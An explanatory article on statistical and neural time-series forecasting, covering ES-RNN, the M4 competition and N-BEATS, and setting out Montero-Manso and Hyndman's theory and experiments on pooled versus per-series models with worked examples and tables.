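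where NNₕ is the network's output for that month. If the January factor is 0.9 and the network's output for January is 0.02, the forecast is 1.02 × 102 × 0.9, or about 94. With an output of zero, the forecast would be exponential smoothing with seasonality but no trend. Smyl removed the linear trend of Holt–Winters so that the network could supply one that bends.

Training adjusts the network's weights and each series' 14 numbers together to reduce the same forecast error. Smyl had previously removed seasonality from the M3 series with a separate statistical procedure before training a network. That network beat classical methods on yearly data but not on monthly data. A separate procedure is usually least reliable at the end of a series, where the forecast begins, and it isn't designed to help the network.

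Details of the design varied with the frequency of the data. For monthly data, the network had four layers of LSTM cells that used their own states from 1, 3, 6 and 12 months earlier. Smyl found that networks without a recurrent state did considerably worse. Training also penalised abrupt changes in the level, which kept seasonal variation out of the level. Smyl thinks the entry might not have won without this penalty. The submitted forecasts were averages over several training runs and over several stages of each run.

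### The M4 competition

The University of Nicosia ran the M4 competition from 1 January to 31 May 2018 and offered €27,000 in prizes. Participants received only the past values and subject of each series, and had to forecast all 100,000. According to the university's *The M Competitions and their far reaching contributions*, 50 of the 248 participants submitted forecasts and prediction intervals for the complete collection.

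Oreshkin, Carpov and colleagues (2019), in *N-BEATS*, give the number and length of the series at each frequency. Subtracting the values that the organisers withheld gives the histories available to participants:

| Frequency | Series | Values to forecast | Shortest history | Average history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 23,000 | 6 | 13 | 31 |
| Quarterly | 24,000 | 8 | 16 | 92 |
| Monthly | 48,000 | 18 | 42 | 216 |
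| Weekly | 359 | 13 | 80 | 1,022 |
| Daily | 4,227 | 14 | 93 | 2,357 |
| Hourly | 414 | 48 | 700 | 854 |

About a quarter of the series described individual firms or products ("micro") and another quarter came from finance. The rest were macroeconomic (19%), industrial (19%), demographic (9%) or from other fields (3%). Yearly, quarterly and monthly series made up 95% of the collection and largely determined the ranking. All values were positive, so the results provide no evidence about intermittent series.

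The organisers ranked point forecasts by OWA and scored 95% prediction intervals separately. These were the leading entries and the best of two other types:

| Rank | Entry | sMAPE (%) | OWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ES-RNN | 11.374 | 0.821 |
| 2 | Combination with learned weights | 11.720 | 0.838 |
| 3 | Weighted combination of statistical methods | 11.845 | 0.841 |
| 8 | Best purely statistical model | 11.986 | 0.861 |
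| 23 | Best purely machine-learning entry | 12.894 | 0.915 |

The organisers' main benchmark was the same average of three smoothing methods as in the 2018 study of M3. ES-RNN's sMAPE was close to 10% lower than the benchmark's, a result that Makridakis and colleagues called the biggest surprise of the competition. Of the 17 most accurate methods, 12 were combinations of mostly statistical methods. The runner-up combined seven statistical methods and one machine learning method, with weights set by an algorithm trained to minimise forecast error. The top two entries also did very well at producing intervals that contained 95% of the outcomes.

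ES-RNN's lead depended on the frequency of the data. Its OWA was 0.778 on yearly data, against 0.788 for the best purely statistical model, and 0.836 against 0.905 on monthly data. *A Hybrid Residual Dilated LSTM end Exponential Smoothing Model*, a 2020 paper that uses a similar design to forecast electricity demand, reports that ES-RNN beat every other submission on the monthly series by all three accuracy measures. Smyl acknowledges that it did poorly on daily and weekly data. Later work traced part of the problem to smoothing coefficients that changed too slowly in training, and tripling their learning rate brought the results level with the best benchmarks.

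The six entries that used only machine learning ranked 23rd, 37th, 38th, 48th, 54th and 57th. None beat the combination benchmark, an average of three smoothing methods, and only one beat the seasonally adjusted naive forecast. B. Trotta, who submitted the best of the six, trained convolutional networks on all the series of each frequency. These networks apply the same learned filters at successive positions in a series. Trotta's code page, *Convolutional neural networks for time series forecasting*, gives the shortage of data in single series as the reason for pooling. Trotta's result shows that a pooled nonlinear network could still lose to the benchmark, so training a separate network for each series, as in the 2018 study, does not explain all six results. The competition's categories do not separate pooled models from per-series ones, so it is unclear from them how the other five were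 trained.

### N-BEATS

The M4 organisers concluded that hybrids and combinations were the way forward. Oreshkin and colleagues set out to show that a network could work without the statistical part of a hybrid. Their model, N-BEATS (neural basis expansion analysis), has no smoothing equations, no seasonal adjustment and no parameters specific to individual series. It takes a window of recent values and forecasts all the required future values at once.

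The network consists of a sequence of blocks. Each block passes its input through four layers with the same nonlinear step as the small network described earlier, max(0, ·). From the result it calculates two sets of coefficients. One set produces a reconstruction of part of the input, which Oreshkin and colleagues call the backcast, and the other produces a partial forecast. The next block receives whatever the reconstruction leaves unexplained:

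xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − x̂ₖ

f = f₁ + f₂ + … + f_K

Here xₖ is the input to block k, x̂ₖ is its backcast and fₖ is its partial forecast. K is the number of blocks.

For example, if the window is 95, 115, 115, 135, one block might reconstruct the trend as 100, 110, 120, 130 and forecast 140 and 150. Subtracting the trend from the window leaves −5, 5, −5, 5. The next block could continue this alternation with −5 and 5, and adding the two forecasts gives 135 and 155.

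In the general version of N-BEATS, each block learns the shapes that it combines. The blocks do not neatly separate trend from season, and Oreshkin and colleagues could not interpret the learned shapes. They also built a version that separates the two by restricting the first group of blocks to smooth polynomials and the second to regular waves. The two versions were almost equally accurate on M4, with OWA scores of 0.797 and 0.798.

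Combining the two gave 0.795, the first strong result on M4 for a purely neural method. The combination's lead over ES-RNN was larger than ES-RNN's lead over the runner-up. Oreshkin and colleagues published this after the competition, when the withheld values were available, but they chose the model's settings using earlier parts of the series. Each version's forecast was the median of 180 networks with different error measures, window lengths and random starting weights. The comparison is fair in this respect, because all the top M4 entries also averaged several models.

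The advantage was widespread but not universal. Oreshkin and colleagues divided M4 into 31 groups by frequency and subject, and reported statistically significant differences between N-BEATS and ES-RNN in 18 of them, mostly in favour of N-BEATS. But on the 10,975 monthly micro series, ES-RNN's sMAPE was lower by 0.34 percentage points. N-BEATS also did well on two other collections after training on each of them. Its sMAPE on M3 was 12.37%, against 13.01% for Theta, and its mean absolute percentage error on 1,311 tourism series was 18.5%, against 20.9% for AutoETS.

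N-BEATS can adapt to different series without storing parameters for each one. Its weights are fixed after training, but it recalculates the coefficients in each block from the input window. Oreshkin and colleagues compare this to a learned fitting procedure in which each block adjusts the fit further, and they speculate that this process accounts for part of the network's accuracy.

They also tested how much the network's structure matters, using ensembles of 18 networks. The full design had an OWA of 0.803. When they fed the original window to every block instead of subtracting the backcasts, the OWA rose to 0.822. When they kept the subtraction but used only the last block's forecast, it was 0.811. A plain network with the same number of layers and neither feature scored 1.030, worse than the seasonally adjusted naive forecast, although it was also nonlinear and trained on the same series.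 Plain networks of about 150 layers are hard to train, so a shallower one might still forecast well.

### Four types of network on the M3 series

In *Statistical, Machine Learning and Deep Learning forecasting methods*, Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2022; published in a journal in 2023) returned to M3 in response to criticism that the 2018 study had neglected newer networks. This time they used all 3,003 series and trained each network on many series at once with Amazon's GluonTS software. Amazon supported the study.

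The researchers tested four types of neural network: DeepAR, a feed-forward network, a transformer and WaveNet. The transformer, first developed for translation, learns how much weight to give to different past values. WaveNet, developed to generate audio, applies filters to values at increasing distances in the past. The researchers trained 50 networks of each type from random starting weights, then took the median forecast for each type and for all 200 networks. For comparison, they averaged the forecasts of ARIMA and AutoETS.

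The table gives sMAPE in per cent. "Steps" are the number of periods ahead, and only the monthly series have forecasts beyond step 8.

| Method | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | Other | All | Steps 1–6 | Steps 7–12 | Steps 13–18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 networks | 15.29 | 8.79 | 13.07 | 4.32 | 12.27 | 10.95 | 12.03 | 15.36 |
| DeepAR | 15.42 | 9.00 | 13.64 | 4.13 | 12.71 | 11.11 | 12.77 | 15.99 |
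| Average of ARIMA and AutoETS | 16.49 | 9.50 | 13.83 | 4.37 | 13.04 | 11.43 | 12.75 | 16.80 |
| Theta | 16.97 | 8.96 | 13.89 | 4.41 | 13.05 | 11.49 | 12.92 | 16.67 |
| AutoETS | 17.00 | 9.68 | 14.14 | 4.37 | 13.34 | 11.65 | 13.12 | 17.18 |
| Feed-forward network | 16.55 | 9.15 | 14.36 | 4.53 | 13.37 | 11.95 | 12.98 | 16.82 |
| Transformer | 16.38 | 9.23 | 14.45 | 4.41 | 13.42 | 11.75 | 13.32 | 17.05 |
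| ARIMA | 17.10 | 10.01 | 14.90 | 4.51 | 13.94 | 12.00 | 13.55 | 18.50 |
| WaveNet | 18.36 | 13.62 | 13.84 | 5.53 | 13.96 | 13.28 | 13.14 | 16.41 |

The 200 networks together had an error 5.9% lower than the average of ARIMA and AutoETS. The result held when the test was repeated on a second, non-overlapping forecast period. But of the four types, only DeepAR beat Theta over all the series, and WaveNet was slightly worse than ARIMA even with 50 copies. Combining different types helped more than using so many networks, since DeepAR and the feed-forward network together had an error of 12.25%.

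The networks performed better relative to the statistical methods at longer horizons. On the 1,045 long monthly series from the 2018 study, the full set of networks was 8.1% less accurate than the statistical average one month ahead, but 8.4% more accurate 18 months ahead. Makridakis and colleagues attribute this to what each method minimises in training. ARIMA and AutoETS minimise the error one step ahead, and their later forecasts build on the earlier ones, while the networks learn to forecast the whole period.

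To test this, the researchers fitted Holt's method to the same series twice, once minimising the error one month ahead and once minimising the average error over 18 months. The second fit gave worse short-term forecasts and better long-term ones. Part of the networks' long-term advantage may therefore come from their training objective, which a small per-series model can also use. The objective can't explain the whole advantage, because DeepAR, as its designers describe it, is trained to predict one step at a time from the true preceding values. It still beat the statistical average by 0.8 percentage points at steps 13–18 on the full collection.

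The improvement required much more computing time. On the 1,045 long monthly series, training the 200 networks and forecasting with them took 20,680 minutes, or about 14 days, against 78 minutes for ARIMA and AutoETS together. sMAPE fell from 10.97% to 10.41% and MASE from 0.88 to 0.86. The search for suitable settings took another 7,289 hours, which the researchers excluded from their comparison. They estimate that 75 networks would have been almost as accurate as 200 and taken about a third of the computing time.

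The study also tested a pooled linear model, which bears on the value of nonlinearity. The model used one set of coefficients for all series of the same frequency and predicted each value from the last 6 values for yearly series, 8 for quarterly and 18 for monthly. Its sMAPE on yearly data was 16.72%, slightly better than that of ARIMA or AutoETS. On quarterly data its sMAPE was 17.52%, far worse than the 9.95% of the seasonally adjusted naive forecast, and on monthly data its sMAPE was 17.57%. Makridakis and colleagues attribute these higher errors to seasonality and long horizons, which they think one linear function cannot handle across so many series.

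Linearity alone cannot explain the linear model's poor quarterly result. A linear model with eight quarterly values as inputs can repeat the value from a year earlier, so it should be able to follow a regular seasonal pattern. The networks had carefully tuned settings and 50 copies of each type, and they could use the subject and starting date of each series. The paper mentions none of these advantages for the linear model, so the gap between the networks and the linear model does not measure the value of nonlinearity alone.

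## The case for pooling: one function fitted to every series

Montero-Manso and Hyndman argue instead that pooled networks forecast well mainly because they learn from the whole collection, and that a linear model can gain from this too. Data from thousands of series let a forecaster fit far more coefficients than any single series would support. The forecaster can use the extra coefficients to add nonlinear terms or to give the model a longer memory.

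Montero-Manso and Hyndman's Proposition 1 shows that a single function can in principle match any set of per-series forecasts, so differences between series, such as those from hospitals and shops, do not by themselves rule out pooling. Their Proposition 2 gives a limit on over-fitting that favours pooled models in large collections.

### Proposition 1: one function can match every per-series forecast

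Take K series with histories X₁, …, X_K. A per-series procedure such as AutoARIMA fits a function fᵢ to each history and uses it to forecast that series. Proposition 1 states that a single function g exists with

g(Xᵢ) = fᵢ(Xᵢ) for every series i.

In the proof, g is a table that pairs each history with its forecast, which works if no two histories are identical. g forecasts a series by looking up its history. Since the table is finite, a polynomial or a large enough network can also fit every entry exactly.

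A per-series procedure uses only the series' history. Provided it involves no randomness, it fits the same function to identical histories and makes the same forecast for both. Their entries therefore agree, so g exists even when two histories are identical. Conversely, a per-series procedure that returned g for every series would reproduce the pooled forecasts.

Regression problems in general lack this property. Suppose a shop predicts sales of ice cream and of umbrellas from temperature alone. On a 25-degree day, both products have the same input but need different predictions, so no single function can serve both. If each product's past sales are also an input, the histories distinguish the products, and one function can predict both.

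Proposition 1 shows that g exists, but not that least squares or network training would find it. The table also gives no forecast for a history that is not in it, and next month every history will be one value longer. Because g matches the per-series forecasts whether they are good or bad, the proposition establishes what a pooled model can express but not how accurately it forecasts.

The proof also relies on g using the whole history, whereas most pooled models use only the last M values. Suppose M is 3 and two series both end in 100, 110, 120. One has risen by 10 every month. The other repeats the cycle 100, 110, 120, 110. Suitable per-series models forecast 130 for the first and 110 for the second, but a pooled model with a memory of three receives the same input for both and must give the same forecast. A forecast of 120 would be wrong by 10 for both series. With a memory of four, the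 first input begins with 90 and the second with 110, so one function can forecast both correctly.

Exact matches are rare in real data, but near matches cause almost the same problem because a smooth function gives similar forecasts for similar windows. A pooled model may therefore need a longer memory than the per-series models it replaces. The forecaster could instead add a label for each series, but Montero-Manso and Hyndman point out that a linear model with separate coefficients for every label is the same as a set of per-series linear models.

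### How one function can treat series differently

To be useful, a pooled function has to work out from a window of recent values how the series behaves. A collection of two series shows what this requires. Both have mean zero and variance one, and both follow a first-order autoregression:

yₜ = φyₜ₋₁ + εₜ

The coefficient φ is 0.9 in the first series, which tends to stay on the same side of its mean, and −0.5 in the second, which tends to switch sides. A forecaster who knows both coefficients has an expected squared error of 1 − φ², which is 0.19 for the first series and 0.75 for the second, or 0.47 on average.

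*The Capacity and Robustness Trade-off* (Han, Ye and Zhan, 2023) derives the best pooled linear rule for series of equal variance. The rule's coefficients depend only on the average of the series' autocorrelations. The autocorrelations here at a lag of one period are 0.9 and −0.5, which average 0.2. With one past value, the best pooled forecast is 0.2yₜ, and its average squared error is 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. Always forecasting zero would give an error of 1, so the pooled rule reduces the error by only 4%.

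A second past value helps more. At a distance of two periods, the autocorrelations are 0.9² = 0.81 and (−0.5)² = 0.25, which average 0.53. The coefficients a and b of the last two values must satisfy

a + 0.2b = 0.2

0.2a + b = 0.53

The solution is a = 0.10 and b = 0.51. The rule gives most weight to the value two periods before the one being forecast, because the relationship between those two values is positive in both series. The average squared error is 1 − 0.2a − 0.53b = 0.71.

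| Rule | Error, φ = 0.9 | Error, φ = −0.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled linear rule, one past value | 0.68 | 1.24 | 0.96 |
| Pooled linear rule, two past values | 0.36 | 1.06 | 0.71 |
| Each series' own coefficient known | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.47 |

For the second series, both pooled rules do worse than always forecasting zero. Using more past values narrows the gap only slightly in this example and cannot close it, since even with unlimited memory the best pooled linear rule has an average error of about 0.67.

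A nonlinear function can come much closer. It first estimates the coefficient from the window by least squares and then applies the estimate to the last value:

φ̂ = (sum of yₛyₛ₋₁) / (sum of yₛ₋₁²), forecast = φ̂yₜ

For the window 1.0, 0.8, 0.9, 0.7, the sums are 2.15 and 2.45, so φ̂ is 0.88 and the forecast is 0.61. For the window −1.2, 0.6, −0.5, 0.7, the sums are −1.37 and 2.05, so φ̂ is −0.67 and the forecast is −0.47. Both windows end in 0.7, but the same function gives forecasts of opposite sign.

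No linear rule can do this, because the estimate is a ratio of sums of products. If a forecaster adds two windows value by value, a linear rule must forecast the sum of the two separate forecasts, here 0.15, whereas the ratio gives 0.54. By the earlier approximation for estimation error, a window of 50 values raises the average squared error by about 2%, from 0.47 to 0.48.

This function is an ordinary per-series autoregression with the estimation step built in, so it does not contain the coefficients 0.9 and −0.5. It is nonlinear in past values, although both series follow linear processes. A pooled network may therefore beat a pooled autoregression because it distinguishes between different linear series, even if none of the series contains nonlinear patterns.

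A network trained on many such series could also improve on least squares. Suppose least squares gives a coefficient estimate of 0.7 from a window of ten values. A per-series model would use 0.7. If every series in the training collection has a coefficient of either 0.9 or −0.5, a network could learn to use a value close to 0.9, since an estimate of 0.7 is much more likely to come from a series whose coefficient is 0.9.

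### Whether networks learn to estimate coefficients

Several studies have examined whether transformers can carry out this kind of estimation. In *How do Transformers Perform In-Context Autoregressive Learning?*, Sander, Giryes and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences of vectors. Each vector was the previous one multiplied by a matrix, and each sequence had its own matrix. The trained networks first estimated the matrix from the window, then applied it to predict the next vector. In a simplified one-layer network, the estimation amounted to one step of gradient descent, a procedure that reduces an error in small steps. The sequences contained no noise, so the task was easier than forecasting sales.

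In *In-Context Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems with Transformers*, Cole, Lu and colleagues (2025) proved that a single transformer with fixed weights can approximate the least-squares forecast for every noisy first-order autoregression whose coefficient lies within a fixed range between 0 and 1. The transformer's squared error, beyond the unavoidable noise, shrinks roughly in proportion to log(T)/T, where T is the length of the window. In their proof, the number of layers grows with the logarithm of T, and they leave open whether a fixed number would be enough.

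Cole and colleagues also proved that a simplified single-layer transformer cannot do this, however long the window. One layer can add up products of past values but cannot divide by the sum of squares in the formula for φ̂. Deeper networks approximate the division in repeated steps. A pooled network therefore needs a suitable structure as well as plenty of data.

Wu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers and Their Roles as Time Series Foundation Models*, extended the existence result to autoregressions with more past values, up to a fixed maximum. Like Proposition 1, these proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. *Transformers as Implicit State Estimators* (2024) provides some evidence that it can, reporting that a transformer trained on many linear systems came closer to the Kalman filter as its window grew. The Kalman filter is the standard method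 for forecasting a linear system with known parameters. In this comparison it was given each system's exact parameters, while the transformer had only the window.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Do Transformers Fail to Forecast Time Series In-Context?* that when a series follows an autoregression, a simplified transformer cannot have a lower expected error than the best linear forecast. For a one-layer network and a finite window, its error is strictly higher, and the difference shrinks no faster than one over the window length. This doesn't contradict the work above, because the benchmark is the best linear rule for that particular process. In a heterogeneous collection, the forecaster doesn't know each process and would have to estimate a separate rule for every series. If all the series followed the same autoregression, a pooled linear model could learn the best rule from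 them, and a network could not improve on it.

### Proposition 2: a limit on over-fitting

Proposition 2 concerns the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's error on new data and its error on the data used to fit it. Suppose a forecaster picks one forecasting function before looking at the data. Its errors, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, are independent. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far the average of n such errors is likely to be from its expected value:

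P(difference of at least t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²)

With 1,000 errors, the probability of a difference of 0.05 or more is at most 2e^(−5), or 1.3%.

Fitting a model means choosing among many functions, and the one chosen may have the lowest error on the history partly by luck. The union bound accounts for this. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, so with 100 candidate functions the limit is 100 times as large. To bring it back to about 1%, the forecaster must allow a difference of 0.07 instead of 0.05. The allowance grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates.

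Let |H| be the number of candidate functions and δ the accepted probability of failure. Setting |H| × 2e^(−2nt²) equal to δ and solving for t gives

t = √[(ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2n]

With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen function's expected error on new data is less than its average error on the history plus t.

Now take K independent series, each with the equivalent of N independent observations, so that n = NK. A pooled method chooses one function from a set J. A per-series method chooses a function from its own set Hᵢ for each series. With three candidates for every series, it has 3 × 3 × … × 3 = 3^K possible combinations for the whole collection. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, Proposition 2 gives these limits on the generalisation gap:

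per-series: √[(ln|H₁| + … + ln|H_K| + ln(2/δ)) / 2NK]

pooled: √[(ln|J| + ln(2/δ)) / 2NK]

Each additional series adds data in both formulas, but it adds another set of candidate functions only in the per-series formula.

A model whose coefficients can take any real value has infinitely many candidates, which would make both limits infinite. Montero-Manso and Hyndman note that computers usually store a number in 64 bits, so each coefficient has at most 2⁶⁴ possible values and the limits are finite. Each coefficient then adds at most 64 × ln 2 ≈ 44.4 to the logarithm of the number of candidates.

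With 1,000 series of effective length 50, 2NK is 100,000. Fitting two parameters per series gives 2,000 parameters, which contribute 88,700 to the numerator, so the limit on the gap is √0.887, or about 0.94. A single autoregression on 25 past values contributes only 1,109, which gives a limit of about 0.11. The term ln(2/δ) is 3.7 for a failure probability of 5% and hardly affects either limit.

The table repeats the calculation for collections of other sizes and adds a network with 5,000 weights, roughly the size of the plain network that Montero-Manso and Hyndman used.

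| Number of series | Two parameters per series | One 25-lag autoregression | One network with 5,000 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.94 | 1.05 | 14.9 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.33 | 4.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.11 | 1.49 |
| 10,000 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.47 |

No error can exceed 1, so a limit above 1 is uninformative. The pooled autoregression has a smaller limit than the separate models once the collection has more than 12 series, because 13 separate models with two parameters each have 26 parameters in total, and the pooled model has 25. The network has a smaller limit than the separate models only when there are more than 2,500 series. The M4 competition's yearly, quarterly and monthly groups each had at least 23,000 series, so by this measure a network with thousands of weights was simpler than all the separate small models combined.

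### Using the extra complexity

If a pooled method and a per-series method fit the history equally well, they have the same guarantee when their numbers of candidates are equal. For autoregressions with one 64-bit coefficient per past value, this leads to a rule about memory. Let Lᵢ be the memory of the model for series i and G the memory of the pooled model. Then

2^(64L₁) × … × 2^(64L_K) = 2^(64G)

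and taking logarithms gives L₁ + … + L_K = G.

The pooled memory can therefore equal the sum of the per-series memories. If 1,000 per-series models each use two past values, a pooled model could use 2,000 with the same limit on over-fitting. Series of 50 values are far too short for that, so their length restricts the pooled memory long before the rule does. But a memory of 25 values, which would be excessive for one short series, is modest for the collection. It also covers two years of monthly data, so the model can learn a seasonal pattern even if the 12-month cycle isn't specified in advance.

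The forecaster can also add powers and products of past values, or use a network, within the same limit on complexity. These models reach the limit with a shorter memory because they have more coefficients for each past value. Proposition 2 depends on the number of candidate functions and not on their form, so it gives no reason to prefer nonlinear terms to a longer memory.

A forecaster can also divide the series into groups and fit one model to each group. Per-series and pooled models are the two extremes, with as many groups as series or only one group. Ten groups with a 25-lag autoregression each have 250 coefficients in total, which raises the limit for 1,000 series from 0.11 to 0.33. This calculation assumes that the forecaster fixes the groups before seeing the data. Choosing them from the data, as clustering does, adds a very large number of candidates, because there are so many ways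 to divide 1,000 series.

### How far the theory supports pooling

The two propositions do not show that one function can be as flexible as the per-series models and also much simpler. A table that reproduces 1,000 arbitrary forecasts must store 1,000 numbers, half as many as the per-series models' 2,000 parameters. A 25-lag autoregression is far simpler, but Proposition 1 does not establish that it can match those forecasts. In the example with coefficients of 0.9 and −0.5, the best pooled linear rule fits badly however many series of each kind the collection contains. Pooling helps if some fairly simple function fits most of the series nearly as well as their own models do, which depends on the data.

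The limits are also too loose to predict accuracy. On the sMAPE scale of 0 to 200, a limit of 0.11 corresponds to 21 points, while the winning entry in M4 had a total sMAPE of about 11. Storing each coefficient in 16 bits instead of 64 would halve the limits but barely change the forecasts. Taken literally, the calculation for 1,000 series implies that the pooled autoregression would be preferred even if its error on the history were 0.8 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Montero-Manso and Hyndman acknowledge that the limits are loose and call choosing the method with the better limit a heuristic.

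The bound is loose partly because it treats all candidate models alike. AutoARIMA penalises extra parameters and exponential smoothing restricts its weights to between 0 and 1, so both are less able to over-fit than the count of candidates implies. The same is true of a network whose training stops early. The theory's prediction that per-series models over-fit more needs support from data. In Montero-Manso and Hyndman's own experiments, per-series models fitted the histories better than pooled ones but had larger generalisation gaps.

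Hoeffding's inequality also requires bounded errors. sMAPE has an upper limit but MASE does not, so a forecaster using MASE has to choose a maximum and ignore anything beyond it. The observations within a series are not independent either, so N stands for an unknown effective number of observations. For example, 60 values from an autoregression with a coefficient of 0.9 carry about as much information about its mean as three independent values. This affects the size of both limits but not which one is larger, since N is the same in each.

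Dependence between series is more serious. If a collection of 1,000 series consisted of 20 copies each of 50 series, it would contain only 50 series' worth of data, and the limit for the 25-lag model would rise from 0.11 to 0.47. Real series are not copies, but a recession or a heatwave can move many of them together. For pretrained forecasters, Wu and colleagues assume only weak dependence instead of independence, and their limit on the gap shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of series.

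Earlier, Kuznetsov and Mariet (2018), in *Foundations of Sequence-to-Sequence Modeling for Time Series*, derived error bounds that allow for correlated series and for behaviour that changes over time. They treated each series as one training example, with its whole history as input. For K weakly correlated series of length T, the bound grows with √(T/K) for a pooled network and with √(log K/T) for small linear models fitted to each series. Ignoring constants and changes in behaviour, the pooled network has the smaller bound for 10,000 series of 60 values (0.08 against 0.39), and the per-series models have the smaller bound for ten series of 10,000 values (0.02 against 32).

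Pooled models usually train on many windows from each series, which gives them more examples than Kuznetsov and Mariet assume in their main analysis. For this kind of training, they found favourable limits both for many short series and for a few long ones, though the limits may be less favourable if the series' behaviour changes. They add that this does not make the pooled model better, because separate functions may fit the series more closely.

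The theory supports pooling only for the average error over a collection. For a single series, Montero-Manso and Hyndman show that the per-series model has an error bound at least as good as the pooled model's when both methods choose from the same candidates. The complexity terms are then equal, but the per-series method picks the candidate that fits that series best, while the pooled method has to use one candidate for all the series.

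### Estimation error against differences between series

Economists have studied the same trade-off in linear models, where they can calculate it more exactly. Pooling avoids estimating each series' coefficients from little data, but the shared coefficients are slightly wrong for every series. Suppose half the series in a large collection have an autoregressive coefficient of 0.5 and half have 0.6, again with variance one. The pooled model uses 0.55, which adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the expected squared error. Estimating the coefficient separately for each series adds about 0.695/n, where 0.695 is the average noise variance and n is the number of observations per series. With 50 observations, this is 0.014, more than five times the error from pooling. Per-series models become more accurate only when each series has more than about 280 observations.

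Pooling can therefore help even when the coefficients differ between series. *Inference for Forecasting Accuracy* (2025) makes the same point and provides a confidence interval for the difference between the two methods' prediction errors, which a forecaster can use to check whether differences between series matter in a given collection.

Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2024), in *Forecasting with panel data*, compared linear models with individual and pooled coefficients on two economic datasets. For house prices in 362 American metropolitan areas, pooling reduced the average squared error by 8%, but individual models did better when the predictors were close to their historical averages. For 187 categories of consumer prices, the individual models had the highest error of all the methods on 44% of the series and the pooled model on 40%. The pooled model did badly on series whose coefficients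 were far from the average.

Pesaran and colleagues got better results with empirical Bayes, which takes a weighted average of a series' own coefficients and those of the group. The less the coefficients differ across series, the more weight the group's coefficients get. This method was more accurate than the individual models for over 90% of the metropolitan areas and 98% of the price categories, and it never had the highest error for any category. Its forecasting models are linear, but it uses the other series to set the weight on each series' own estimates, as a pooled network might learn to do.

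## How much comes from nonlinearity and how much from pooling

Montero-Manso and Hyndman compared a pooled autoregression with per-series methods such as ARIMA on 17 collections to measure how much pooling contributes without nonlinearity. On some of these collections, they then measured what nonlinearity adds by replacing the linear model with polynomials, boosted trees or a network, keeping the data and memory the same.

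### Pooled linear models with a long memory

One of these collections consists of 617 monthly series from the M1 competition, whose results appeared in 1982. Montero-Manso and Hyndman fitted a single autoregression to all of them, trying every number of past values that the shortest series allowed. With about 25 past values, it had a lower MASE than AutoARIMA, AutoETS and Theta. AutoARIMA uses about 1,600 parameters for these series, or two to three for each, while the pooled model has 25 in total. The researchers also had to specify the 12-month cycle for the per-series methods, but not for the pooled model.

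The pooled model's error fell by almost 30% when its memory grew from 12 months to 13. Montero-Manso and Hyndman attribute such jumps to the mixture of seasonal and non-seasonal series. With 13 past values, a single linear rule can serve both kinds:

fₜ₊₁ = yₜ + yₜ₋₁₁ − yₜ₋₁₂

This rule takes the latest value and adds last year's change for the same month. If sales rose from 100 in November to 130 in December last year and stand at 110 this November, the forecast for this December is 140. In a slowly changing series without seasonality, last year's change is small, so the forecast stays close to the latest value. A model with a memory of 12 values cannot use this rule, because the rule needs the last 13.

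Montero-Manso and Hyndman found the memory of 25 by comparing errors on the withheld months. A forecaster would have to choose the memory before seeing those months, for example by testing several on earlier parts of the series, and might choose a worse one.

With a long enough memory, the pooled linear model beat every per-series method on most of the other collections too, including hospital visits, electricity use and cash withdrawals. It beat only two of the three per-series methods on a collection of 72 mostly simulated series and on a collection of American economic indicators. The best memory length for the economic indicators was close to 400 months, or more than 30 years. On two collections of intermittent series, longer memories made forecasts worse, but the pooled model with a short memory still beat the per-series methods by a wide margin.

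The pooled model faced an easier test in some of these comparisons than in others. The researchers left out series shorter than the memory when they tested long memories on M4 and parts of M1 and M3. ARIMA was too slow for the Wikipedia traffic data, where Theta was the only per-series method compared.

The pooled and per-series models usually also differed in memory. The cleanest test of pooling used recordings of a double pendulum, whose motion is chaotic. Both models were linear autoregressions with the same memory, and the pooled one forecast better at most memory lengths. The recordings all came from the same kind of experiment, so this result may not hold for a varied collection.

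### What nonlinear terms add

The pooled linear model did less well on the full set of 1,428 monthly M3 series. Its error fell as its memory grew to the length of the shortest series, but the model never came close to the accuracy of the per-series methods. Adding squares of the past values made the forecasts slightly worse, while adding cubes as well made them clearly better. With default settings, boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, did worse than the linear model. The five-layer network was the best of the pooled models and came close to the per-series methods.

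When Montero-Manso and Hyndman used only the longer M3 series, which let a model use more past values, the pooled linear model beat the per-series methods. The nonlinear models generally needed fewer past values than the linear model to reach the same accuracy, so nonlinear terms and additional past values can partly replace each other.

Nonlinear terms helped on most of the M1, M3, M4 and tourism collections, and they could be as simple as the squares of past values. On the 23,000 yearly M4 series, a pooled model with 24 coefficients, for 12 past values and their squares, had a MASE of 3.01, which would have placed second in the competition on that measure. On the quarterly series, the network would have placed third, and a linear model with 14 coefficients beat Theta.

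Polynomials are risky for long horizons, however. In an 18-month forecast, a cubic model feeds each prediction into the next step and cubes it again. On the monthly M1 data, its errors exploded.

### Fit to the past and errors on new data

Montero-Manso and Hyndman compared one-step errors within the histories with one-step errors on new data. The per-series methods, AutoARIMA, AutoETS and Theta, tended to fit the histories better than the pooled models did, but their errors rose more on new data. This suggests that they did not fail because they were unable to represent complex patterns, since they would then have fitted the histories badly. The rise in error, or generalisation gap, was smallest for the pooled linear model. The network's gap was also smaller than those of the per-series methods, despite its thousands of weights. Some gap is unavoidable even when a model has exactly the right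 form, because its coefficients have to be estimated.

Montero-Manso and Hyndman conclude that the per-series models suffer mainly from over-fitting and less from an inability to represent complex patterns. Their evidence supports the first point better than the second, because a model can fit a history closely by adapting to chance variation and still miss a real pattern. The pooled network also usually beat the pooled linear model on these collections, so the linear model missed some predictable structure.

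Another experiment tested whether a pooled model benefits from extra coefficients when the series in each group are no more alike than those in the whole collection. The researchers divided the 48,000 monthly M4 series at random into ten groups of 4,800 and fitted a separate pooled autoregression to each. This increased the number of coefficients tenfold, and the forecasts were better than those from both the undivided pooled model and the per-series methods. Twenty past values in each group's model were enough for good results. Random division also helped on most of the other collections in the M1, M3, M4 and tourism data.

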